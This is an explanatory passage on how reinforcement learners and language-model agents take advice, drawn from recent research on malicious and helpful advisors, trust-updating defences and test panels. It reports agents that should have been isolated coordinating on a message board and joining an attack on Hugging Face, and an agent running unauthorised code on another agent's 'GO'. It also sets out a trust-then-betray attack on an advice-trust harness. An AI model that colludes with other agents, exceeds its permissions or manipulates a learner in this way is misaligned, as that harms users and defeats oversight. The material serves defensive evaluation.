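A learner's own knowledge protects it better as it gains experience. A robot that has practised on a floor for months can check a suggestion against accurate Q-values before it moves, as Peer Learning's critic does. On a new floor, its Q-table is empty, but its trust in the advisor is at its highest. There the robot needs a limit that doesn't depend on the advisor's record, such as a sensor that stops it at an edge or a rule against taking any irreversible step on one advisor's word. A programmed robot will apply such a rule to every message, but an agent built on a language model may be open to persuasion. *Under the Influence*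 (2026) tests this with benevolent and malicious advisors.

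## Advising with language models

A designer who uses a language model as the advisor doesn't have to train an expert first, because the model already has general knowledge about floors, doors and stairs. But the model usually hasn't been trained on the learner's task, so it is often an honest but weak advisor. A language model can also receive advice. It can use reasons as well as recommended actions, so a malicious advisor can give it false reasons.

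### Turning text into an action

Unlike an ordinary advisor, which outputs one of the learner's actions, a language model outputs text, so a program has to describe the state in words and convert the reply into an action. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, did this for a learner that defends a simulated network of 13 computers. The advisor was a model trained on cybersecurity text, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Their program searches the reply for the first valid action and the first valid computer name. If either is missing, it picks the possible option that is most similar to the reply.

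Similar wording doesn't guarantee a sensible action. When Tholl and colleagues used the same kind of similarity score to grade candidate advisors, a reply that ignored a compromised main server scored 0.87, while a reasonable reply to another question scored 0.76. They switched to grading by hand, and the best of four models scored 45.5 out of 100.

The wording of the prompt also affected the advice. The chosen model favoured computers with "enterprise" in their names, even when the instructions gave another computer priority. After the researchers replaced the names with neutral labels, the model favoured the first computer listed, so they ordered the list by importance.

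Some replies contain no usable action, and Shihab and colleagues treat these as no advice. *LLM-Explorer* (2025) reduces the number of replies needed by having the model give a probability for each action instead of a single move. The model reviews the learner's last episode and sets probabilities that guide the learner's exploration for the next several episodes.

### Ways to use the suggestion

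In the network task, the learner at first takes the advisor's action, and an extra term in its update, −log π(advised action), makes its own policy more likely to choose that action. After 32 episodes, both influences fall by a quarter of their original strength every eight episodes, reaching zero at episode 64. The advised learner began with an average reward of about 55 instead of 25 and reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner. Its final performance was about the same as without advice.

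Advice that named a single action made the learner too certain of its choice, so it almost never tried other actions. After 80 episodes of training only on such advice, the learner gave its preferred action a probability of 99.96%, compared with 54.86% for an agent that had trained without advice for 10,000 episodes. When Tholl and colleagues converted the advice into probabilities for all the actions, average reward after the advice ended rose from about 59 to 68.

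A less forceful method adds the suggestion to the learner's observations and lets ordinary reinforcement learning determine whether to follow it. Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, did this in BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with written instructions. They checked 30 suggestions by hand and found that 73% were optimal. In the hardest task, a suggestion every five steps raised the success rate from 17.2% to 29.5%, but a suggestion every ten steps raised it only to 18.9%. Perfect suggestions raised it to 42.1%. In the easiest task, learners succeeded every time by the end of training with or without advice, but advised learners reached 50% success after 120,000 steps instead of 1.08 million.

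The learner still has to discover what the extra input means. Tholl and colleagues tried the same idea with a trained reinforcement learner as the advisor, and found no evidence that their learner connected the recommendations with the matching actions. This may be because the network task has many more actions than BabyAI. When they also made the learner follow the advice at first, it did well until the advice stopped, then did worse than a learner that had never received any.

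### How long to keep the advice

The network learner's schedule ignores how well the learner is doing. *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method that accounts for this. It stores the model's suggestions with the learner's own experience, and their influence on learning becomes negligible once the learner's policy is better than the advice.

Fading the advisor's guidance also helps when the learner is a language model in training. *RetireOPD* (2026) compared three fixed weights for the guidance. The largest, 0.1, gave the fastest early progress, but the middle one, 0.01, gave the highest final success rate. In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026), learners with constant guidance stopped improving early. Removing the guidance at step 200 worked better than reducing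 it gradually until the end of training. The Mario learners that kept repeating old advice showed the same pattern.

This pattern depends on the learner being able to surpass its advisor. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026) returned to the network task in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They improved the prompt, which raised the advisor's average reward by about 35%, to roughly 70. A small learner that copied this advisor for 240 episodes and then stopped learning did better than both an unadvised learner and one whose advice faded. They tried several ways to continue learning from rewards, but none consistently beat the advisor. They suggest that a network can have several good defences, so the rewards may lead the learner away from the one it was taught.

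Poor advice at the start may do little lasting harm in an easy task. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) reports that language-model advice sometimes made an agent alternate between the same few actions or walk in a loop. To study the effect of quality, the researchers hand-wrote advice at three quality levels and used it to start learners' training in three tasks. In the two easier tasks, all three levels led to similar results within a million steps.

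### When the model is confidently wrong

A learner that keeps asking a weak advisor can do worse than one that never asks. In one BabyAI task, Shihab and colleagues found that a learner that never asked had an average return of 0.093, while one that asked at every step had 0.056. Their system, which estimates the value of an answer before asking, reached 0.122 with 75 calls instead of 3,408. But it did no better than a learner that made about the same number of calls early in each episode, so the main benefit came from asking rarely. In a second task, the system scored 0.116, slightly less than the 0.124 for never asking.

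Another approach is to rely on the model less when it is unsure. Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, run a small language model eight times on each state, switching off random parts of its network, and average the results. They calculate an uncertainty H, which is 0 if the average puts all its probability on one action and 1 if it treats all actions alike. The learner then draws its action from the mixture

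(1 − H) × advisor's probabilities + H × learner's probabilities

This gives no protection when the model assigns high probability to a wrong action. Suppose the advisor assigns 98% probability to a harmful action and 0.5% to each of the other four. H is then about 0.08, so the advice gets 92% of the weight. Even if the learner has learned never to take the harmful action, it will take it 90% of the time, because what it has learned doesn't affect the weights.

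In a task that required fetching a key and unlocking a door, the mixture succeeded in 99.9% of episodes on a small grid and 99.7% on a larger one. Without the uncertainty estimate, the figures were 94.0% and 72.3%. These results come from a single random seed and an advisor that had trained on optimal routes and matched them 99% of the time. On the small grid, the system failed only once in 1,000 training episodes, even though the learner did not update its policy during the first 50. The early successes must therefore have come mostly from the advisor, which was too accurate for the experiment to show what happens when confident advice is wrong.

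*MIRA* (2026) describes a system that discards suggestions below a confidence threshold but lets some confident errors through. Asking the model again may not reveal these errors because, as Shihab and colleagues note, repeated calls with the same prompt tend to reproduce the same error.

They also check advice against the learner's own estimates. The learner keeps a range of plausible values for each action, and accepts a suggested action only if the low end of that action's range is close enough to the highest value plausible for any action. In tests with deliberately corrupted advice, the learner accepted about 47% of wrong suggestions and 65% of correct ones. When half the advice was corrupt, switching the check off slightly increased the average return, by 0.022 and 0.026 in the two tasks, because the check had also blocked so much good advice.

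A larger model may be wrong less often. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to cross a frozen lake on an 8-by-8 grid, then moved it to smaller grids without further training. When the policy's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, it queries a language model for help. The table shows results on the 4-by-4 grid.

| Advisor's size (billions of parameters) | Success rate | Share of the policy's choices it changed |
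|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 0% | – |
| 0.5 | 0% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 43% |
| 3 | 0% | 65% |
| 7 | 0% | 96% |
| 14 | 7% | 53% |
| 32 | 95% | 46% |
| 72 | 95% | 64% |

The models with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters changed the policy's choice about equally often, but only the larger one helped. How often an advisor disagrees is therefore a poor guide to whether it is right. On the smaller grids, the policy was uncertain enough to ask at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that it chose good moments to ask. On grids of the original size, where the policy already did well, no advisor helped noticeably. *ASK in the Dark* (2026) extended the method to three tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, and the new version beat both the original method and the unaided policy.

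### When the agent receiving advice is a language model

A Q-learner that follows bad advice uses the resulting reward to correct an entry in its table. A language-model agent reads advice along with its instructions, and its parameters usually stay fixed while it works, so it carries an experience into the next task only if a written record remains in its input. *AdviSD* (2026) adds the advice to a single request and then drops it, so the advice doesn't stay in the agent's history.

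In some of these systems, only the advisor learns. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) trains a small model to write advice for a larger one whose parameters never change. The small model's reward depends on the quality of the larger model's output, and with training its advice becomes more specific and easier to act on. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) reports that the advised models followed most advice fully or in part. As with Q-Teaching, the reward determines whether the advisor learns to help or to mislead.

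The danger became clear in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Under the Influence* describes an agent that had reasoned against doing unauthorised harm but ran unauthorised code after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

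### Six models and an advisor that knows the answer

In *Under the Influence*, Sasha Robinson and colleagues tested six models in three tasks based on real scams, malware sites and software flaws. In the web task, the agent follows links to find a safe game download. In the shopping task, it picks the best of four listings, one of which is a scam. In the code task, it is given four proposed changes to a program and chooses the one that repairs it safely. The models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8.

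The advisor, GPT-5, had the right answer in every case and was instructed either to argue for it or to steer the agent away from it. The agent was told only that the message was a suggestion from an external advisor. For one set of car listings, the helpful advisor warned that a convertible was suspiciously cheap, while the malicious one presented the same price as a bargain.

| Task | Cases | No advice | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
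|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Shopping | 10 | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code | 10 | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice reduced the average success rate by 40.6 points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. In the shopping task, agents given malicious advice succeeded less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from choosing a listing at random. Models that did well alone were not clearly better at resisting bad advice.

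Claude Opus 4.8's success rate in the web task fell from 75% to zero, but this was a change in only three of four cases. The prompts also described the web task as a game because Grok 4.5 had refused to continue otherwise. The advisor always had the correct answer, which made it unusually good in the helpful condition and unusually dangerous in the malicious one.

The agents could often tell good advice from bad when the researchers asked them to. On a scale from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step), they rated malicious advice −0.47 on average and helpful advice 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models trusted the advisor too readily and suggest that training models to satisfy users may be the cause.

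### Judging the source and the message

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a similar gap in over a million trials with six models. The models reliably detected made-up statistics when they examined a single source, but accepted the same statistics when they combined several sources. Sometimes a model noted in its reasoning that the statistics were made up and endorsed the source anyway.

*Under the Influence* describes a 2025 study by Addison Wu and colleagues in which language models did well at taking a speaker's incentives into account in controlled tests, but less well with realistic material such as online advertising.

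*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) separates judging the source from judging the message. The listener judges the source by asking whether the speaker is competent and well-intentioned, the first two parts of the cooperative assumption, and judges the message by checking it against what the listener already knows. A claim of expertise is cheap talk, so it carries little information if the speaker's interests may differ from the listener's.

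The paper treats giving in to a user as a comparison between how convinced the agent is that the user is right and how convinced it needs to be before it gives in. Pressure can lower the conviction the agent needs without changing how convinced it is. An agent that always gives in will look excellent when users are right, so a test has to include users who are wrong.

This account suggests that the agents in *Under the Influence* had too low a threshold. Robinson and colleagues added a warning to the agent's instructions that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and that the agent should follow it only if it believed the recommendation was correct. This raised success under malicious advice by 18.1 points but lowered it under helpful advice by 15.6. A higher threshold would have this effect because the agent would reject more advice of both kinds. In the code task, the warning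 improved success under malicious advice by only 0.8 points.

### A harness that rates advice before using it

Robinson and colleagues also built a "vigilance harness", a program that keeps the advisor's arguments away from the part of the system that chooses an action. It calls the model three separate times. The first call extracts the recommended action from the advice. The second, which is not given the advisor's arguments, assigns that action a rating v from −1 to 1. The third chooses an action as if there were no advisor.

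The harness stores its trust in the advisor as a number λ between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. It first converts the rating into the likelihood that a helpful advisor would make such a suggestion:

h = (1 + v) / 2

It then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, to calculate a revised level of trust:

p = hλ / [hλ + (1 − h)(1 − λ)]

Finally, it moves part of the way from the old trust to the revised one:

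new λ = λ + α × |v| × (p − λ)

The experiments used a step size α of 0.5. If the rating is −0.5, h and p are both 0.25, and the new trust is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.5) = 0.4375.

The harness compares this trust, λ, with τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone. If the advised action differs from the agent's own choice, the harness follows the advice only when λ is greater than τ. Unlike the trust weights for reinforcement learners, λ depends only on the model's ratings, not on what happens after the agent acts.

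| | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| Ignoring the advisor | 71.2% | 71.2% |

The harness regained 36.4 points under attack but lost 17.2 under helpful advice. Compared with ignoring the advisor, it scored 4.3 points lower under attack and 2.7 points higher with helpful advice. With so few cases, neither difference is strong evidence that the harness is better or worse than ignoring the advisor.

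The update formula helps explain why the harness rejected so much good advice. After one suggestion with a positive rating v, trust is 0.5 + v²/4. If the trust threshold τ is 0.7, the harness follows a suggestion that differs from the agent's own choice only if v is above about 0.89. Helpful suggestions had an average rating of 0.92 in the code task but only 0.65 in the shopping task, where the harness did just 4 points better than an agent without advice. With ratings of 0.6, trust rises above 0.7 only after three suggestions in a row, but the shopping and code tasks each involve a single decision.

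After a single suggestion, trust always lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so the harness accepts every first suggestion when τ is 0.2 and rejects every one when τ is 0.8. At 0.2, it succeeded 0% of the time under attack and 100% with help in the shopping and code tasks. At 0.8, its results were within about two points of those without advice. Setting τ to 0.5 accepts any first suggestion with a positive rating. Compared with setting τ to the agent's estimated ability, this lowered success under attack by about 8 points in both the shopping and code tasks, but raised success with help by 17 points in the code task and 22 in the shopping task. In the web task, it made results much worse with both attack and help. The models gave even the right links there an average rating of only 0.05, so the ratings were a poor guide to whom to trust.

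The harness also depends on the model recognising harmful actions. In a test with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, the models rated harmful moves less accurately, and the simple warning worked better than the harness when the advice was malicious. Models also produce less output with the warning, so it may be better suited to decisions that warrant little computation.

The malicious advisor in these experiments was hostile from the start, but an advisor that begins with good suggestions could later get a harmful one followed. If it gives five good suggestions, each rated 0.9, in a task with many steps, trust rises to 0.97. If the sixth leads to a virus and the model correctly rates it −0.9, trust falls only to 0.80. That is still above a τ of 0.7, so the harness follows the suggestion despite the model's rating.

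## Testing an advising scheme

Under attack, an agent with the vigilance harness succeeded more than twice as often as an unprotected agent, but an agent that ignored the advisor did slightly better still. A tester who left out the agent that ignored the advisor would have overrated the harness. The choice of measure also matters, because one scheme can look better early in training and another at the end.

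### Four measures of benefit

Suppose a robot trains for 500 episodes, either alone or under one of two advising schemes. Every 100 episodes, the tester pauses training and scores the robot from 0 to 100 while it acts without advice.

| Episodes of training | No advice | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 200 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| 300 | 50 | 65 | 70 |
| 400 | 65 | 68 | 85 |
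| 500 | 75 | 70 | 90 |
| Pieces of advice | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |

Early gain is the advised learner's lead over an unadvised one at an early check that the tester chooses beforehand, here episode 100. Final performance is the score at the end of training. The area under the learning curve is the sum of the scores throughout training, and dividing it by the number of checks gives the average score. Gain per piece of advice is the increase in average score divided by the number of pieces the advisor gave.

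| Measure | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| Early gain | +40 | +10 |
| Final performance, compared with no advice | −5 | +15 |
| Average score (46 without advice) | 62.6 | 62.0 |
| Gain in average score per 100 pieces of advice | 1.7 | 8.0 |

Scheme A suits a robot that has to be useful within 100 episodes, and scheme B suits one that will work for years. Their average scores are almost equal, although their curves look quite different, and which scheme has the higher average depends on when training stops. After 300 episodes, A leads by 58 to 45. If every learner stays at its final score, B leads by 76 to 66 at episode 1,000, and by episode 2,200 even the learner without advice has a higher average than A.

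Testers have to score the learner while it acts without advice. In experiments by Omidshafiei and colleagues, teams earned high scores while their advisors dictated every move, but did badly without them.

The gain per piece of advice also depends on what the tester counts. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) count advice when the user gives it, but not when the learner reuses it from memory. This is a fair measure of the user's effort, but it doesn't reflect how heavily the learner relies on the advice.

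### Comparisons for a fair test

Comparing advised learners with an unadvised one shows how much practice alone would have achieved. Without this comparison, Golivand and colleagues could have missed that their ladder rule did harm in Kangaroo. The unadvised learner also needs good settings, since a badly tuned one makes any advice look useful. In their 2025 experiments, Dagenais and David chose settings that favoured the unadvised learner. On a frozen lake of 12 by 12 squares, the unadvised learner reached the goal about 700 times in 10,000 episodes, while a learner with confident human advice about 10% of the squares reached it about 9,800 times. When the advisor's stated uncertainty was 0.6 or more, advised learners were not significantly better than the unadvised one. The human advisor was one of the researchers and knew the full map, so the result shows what a well-informed person could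 contribute rather than what a typical user would.

To test a rule for timing advice, the tester can have the same advisor give the same number of suggestions at random moments. If the learner does just as well with random timing, the rule adds nothing. In the Atari experiments with a large advice budget, asking at random came close to the best rule.

To test whether the advisor's knowledge matters, the tester can keep the timing of the advice but replace each suggestion with a random action. This checks whether the learner benefits only from trying more varied actions. Peer Learning makes that plausible, since its agents did nearly as well when they picked among their peers' suggestions at random.

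All the learners also need the same number of steps in the environment, including steps the advisor controlled and steps used to evaluate it. Otherwise, the advised learner may do better only because it benefited from more experience. Suppose scheme A uses 200 episodes to evaluate its advisor before the robot starts to learn. Its scores at the five checks become 0, 0, 50, 60 and 65, and its average falls from 62.6 to 35, well below the 46 for no advice. If the advisor was trained solely to help this learner, the steps used to train it count too.

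### People as advisors

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways for people to help a learner in Mountain Car. Ten people recommended the learner's next action, left or right, and ten others judged its last action as good or bad. None had experience with machine learning, and the researchers explained the solution to all of them beforehand. At each step, a person had half a second to press a key or do nothing. Each session lasted one episode and ended when the person thought the learner had mastered the task or got tired of helping. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* gives the figures.

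| | Advice on the next action | Scores for the last action |
|---|---|---|
| Share that was correct | 94.9% | 48.5% |
| Share of steps on which people responded | 47.3% | 26.9% |

The difference in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance. People who advised on actions also stayed engaged for longer, giving advice on more than twice as many steps. The evidence that they responded at a higher rate is weaker. A gap that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time if the two styles did not differ, and Bignold and colleagues called it significant only because they had raised the cut-off from the usual 5% to 11.46%. Most people in both groups were content with the time they had spent.

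The scores were about as accurate as coin flips, and Bignold and colleagues suspect delay was the reason. In Mountain Car, the best action usually stays the same for many steps, so advice to go right is usually still correct if it arrives one step late. A beginner's actions change almost at random, so a late "good" may reward a different action from the one the person saw. The errors in action advice were concentrated in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, which is consistent with this explanation. People also preferred to praise, with 66% of scores positive.

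Action advice would probably lose some of this advantage in a task where the best action changes at every step. Since everyone knew the solution, the 95% figure measures how well people can quickly apply a simple rule, not how well they would advise on an unfamiliar task.

### Replacing people with simulated users

Testing with people is slow and expensive, and because they learn the task as they go, it is hard to repeat an experiment under the same conditions. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) replaces people with programs that already have a solution to the task. The tester sets each program's accuracy (the chance that its advice is correct) and availability (the chance that it responds at a given step).

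The researchers created 36 simulated users by setting both how often they gave help and how often it was accurate to 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. They ran each user 100 times in Mountain Car. A little mostly accurate help sped up learning a great deal, and further help added less and less. Performance dropped most when accuracy fell to 40%, making the user wrong more often than right. These users scored the learner's past actions, so the results may not hold for action advice.

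*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* simulates action advice from three kinds of user. The "realistic" user has the accuracy and availability from the human trial, the "optimistic" user has 100% for both, and the "pessimistic" user has half the realistic values. Because the pessimistic user is both less accurate and less available than the realistic one, comparing them can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of availability.

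### What simulated users miss

*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* lists five other human traits that its experiment leaves out: delay, a preference for praise or criticism, gaps in knowledge, preconceptions about the task, and shifting goals. Delay alone can change where errors occur. Suppose the best action changes once every 20 steps and a person is always one step late. That person is right 95% of the time but wrong at every change, while a simulated user with 95% accuracy and random errors is wrong at only one change in 20.

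People also time their help differently from simulated users. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm in 24 training runs. They could take control and correct the robot, which is more forceful than naming an action. Many simulated users step in when a single action is bad, but these people tended to wait until the robot had stopped making progress. Their corrections were often worse than their demonstrations.

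Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a new simulated user. It measures how much the expected reward from the robot's position has risen over the last few steps, and is more likely to step in if the rise is below a threshold. They used it to rank six learning methods and got the same order as with real people. Simulated users that reacted to single bad actions, or stepped in at random as often as people did, matched the human ranking less well. However, the new model needs a trained expert to estimate the expected reward.

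Treating an advisor's availability as fixed ignores tiredness and loss of interest. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) tracked the share of people who taught a robot more after positive feedback. Over five rounds, it fell from 54% to 29% in one group and from 47% to 27% in the other.

Averages can also hide large differences between people. In *GUIDE* (2024), 50 people gave agents real-time feedback, and the 15 who scored highest on cognitive tests trained better agents than the group as a whole. In *InterPReT* (2026), 34 people taught an agent to drive, with an average score of 49.3. The researchers excluded one more person, whose agent scored 7.3, less than the 7.7 for an agent that only steered left. Excluding an outlier is reasonable when comparing teaching methods, but someone who plans to let the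 public advise a robot needs to know how such a person's advice would affect it.

Many people wouldn't choose to give advice on actions. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two learning robots and collected 204 answers about how they would help. Some people would have corrected or praised the robot, while others wanted to add a sensor, provide a map, remove some of the furniture, or leave the robot alone. The participants didn't teach a robot live, so they might behave differently in practice.

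Human studies remain small. *MILE* (2025) had ten people correct a real robot whenever they wished, and *BlenDAgger* (2026) had 14 non-experts do so in two-hour sessions. *BlenDAgger* updated the robot's policy with expert data between rounds to keep conditions equal, so it did not measure the cumulative effect of the participants' own corrections.

### A panel of test advisors

Before relying on an advising scheme, a tester can try it with a series of advisors, from perfect to malicious. The tester should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable compared with learning alone. If the loss is larger than that with any kind of advisor, the tester has a reason not to rely on the scheme where that kind of advisor might appear.

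| Test advisor | What it does | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Always names the best action | The learner does no better than without advice over the same number of steps |
| Random | Names actions at random | The learner gains as much as with the perfect advisor, or has not recovered by the end of training |
| Honest but weak | Is right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, or answers one step late | Final performance is below that of an unadvised learner at the accuracy expected in use |
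| Trained for another task | Knows the floor as it was before someone moved the charger | The learner still heads for the old location at the end of training |
| Self-interested | Earns a toll when the learner enters one corridor | The learner earns less than it would alone while the advisor collects more tolls |
| Malicious from the start | Names the worst action everywhere, or only where it does most harm | The loss exceeds the limit, on average or in any single run |
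| Good until trusted | Gives perfect advice until the learner relies on it most, then names the worst action | The learner takes an irreversible step on its word, or the loss exceeds the limit |

If the scheme includes a defence against bad advice, the tester should run the perfect advisor with the defence on and with it off. A defence can slow a method down even when nobody is attacking, as it did for BRNES, which was the slowest of the three methods in tests without attackers.

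The advisor in the last row should turn malicious when the learner's trust weight peaks, not at a fixed episode. If a scheme phases out advice by episode 500, a betrayal at episode 600 has no effect, so the scheme passes too easily. A second version of the advisor should give honest advice again whenever its influence falls, because an attacker that did this caused far more mistakes under multiplicative weights than one that betrayed the learner once. An even harder test is to train the advisor against the scheme by rewarding it whenever the learner loses reward, which can uncover attacks the tester did not think of.

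Estimating the chance of a rare accident takes many runs. If no robot falls down the stairs in 100 independent runs, the chance of a fall could still be as high as about 3% per run, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### The limits of small test environments

Most published experiments cover only a few rows of this panel. In November 2026, *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* still used only simulated advisors that were right at least 90% of the time.

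The usual test environments also make some problems look easier than they are. On a small grid, a learner can visit every square thousands of times, so it has many chances to correct bad advice. A robot in a large building may reach a particular doorway only once a week. In Mountain Car, one short rule solves the task, and late advice is usually still correct. In Pac-Man and the Atari games, the score quickly exposes many mistakes, and losing a game wastes only time.

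A method that works in one of these environments may fail in a larger one. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes a method that adds human feedback to the reward. It worked for all types of users in a grid world but was ineffective in Infinite Mario, a more complex platform game, even when experts gave the feedback.
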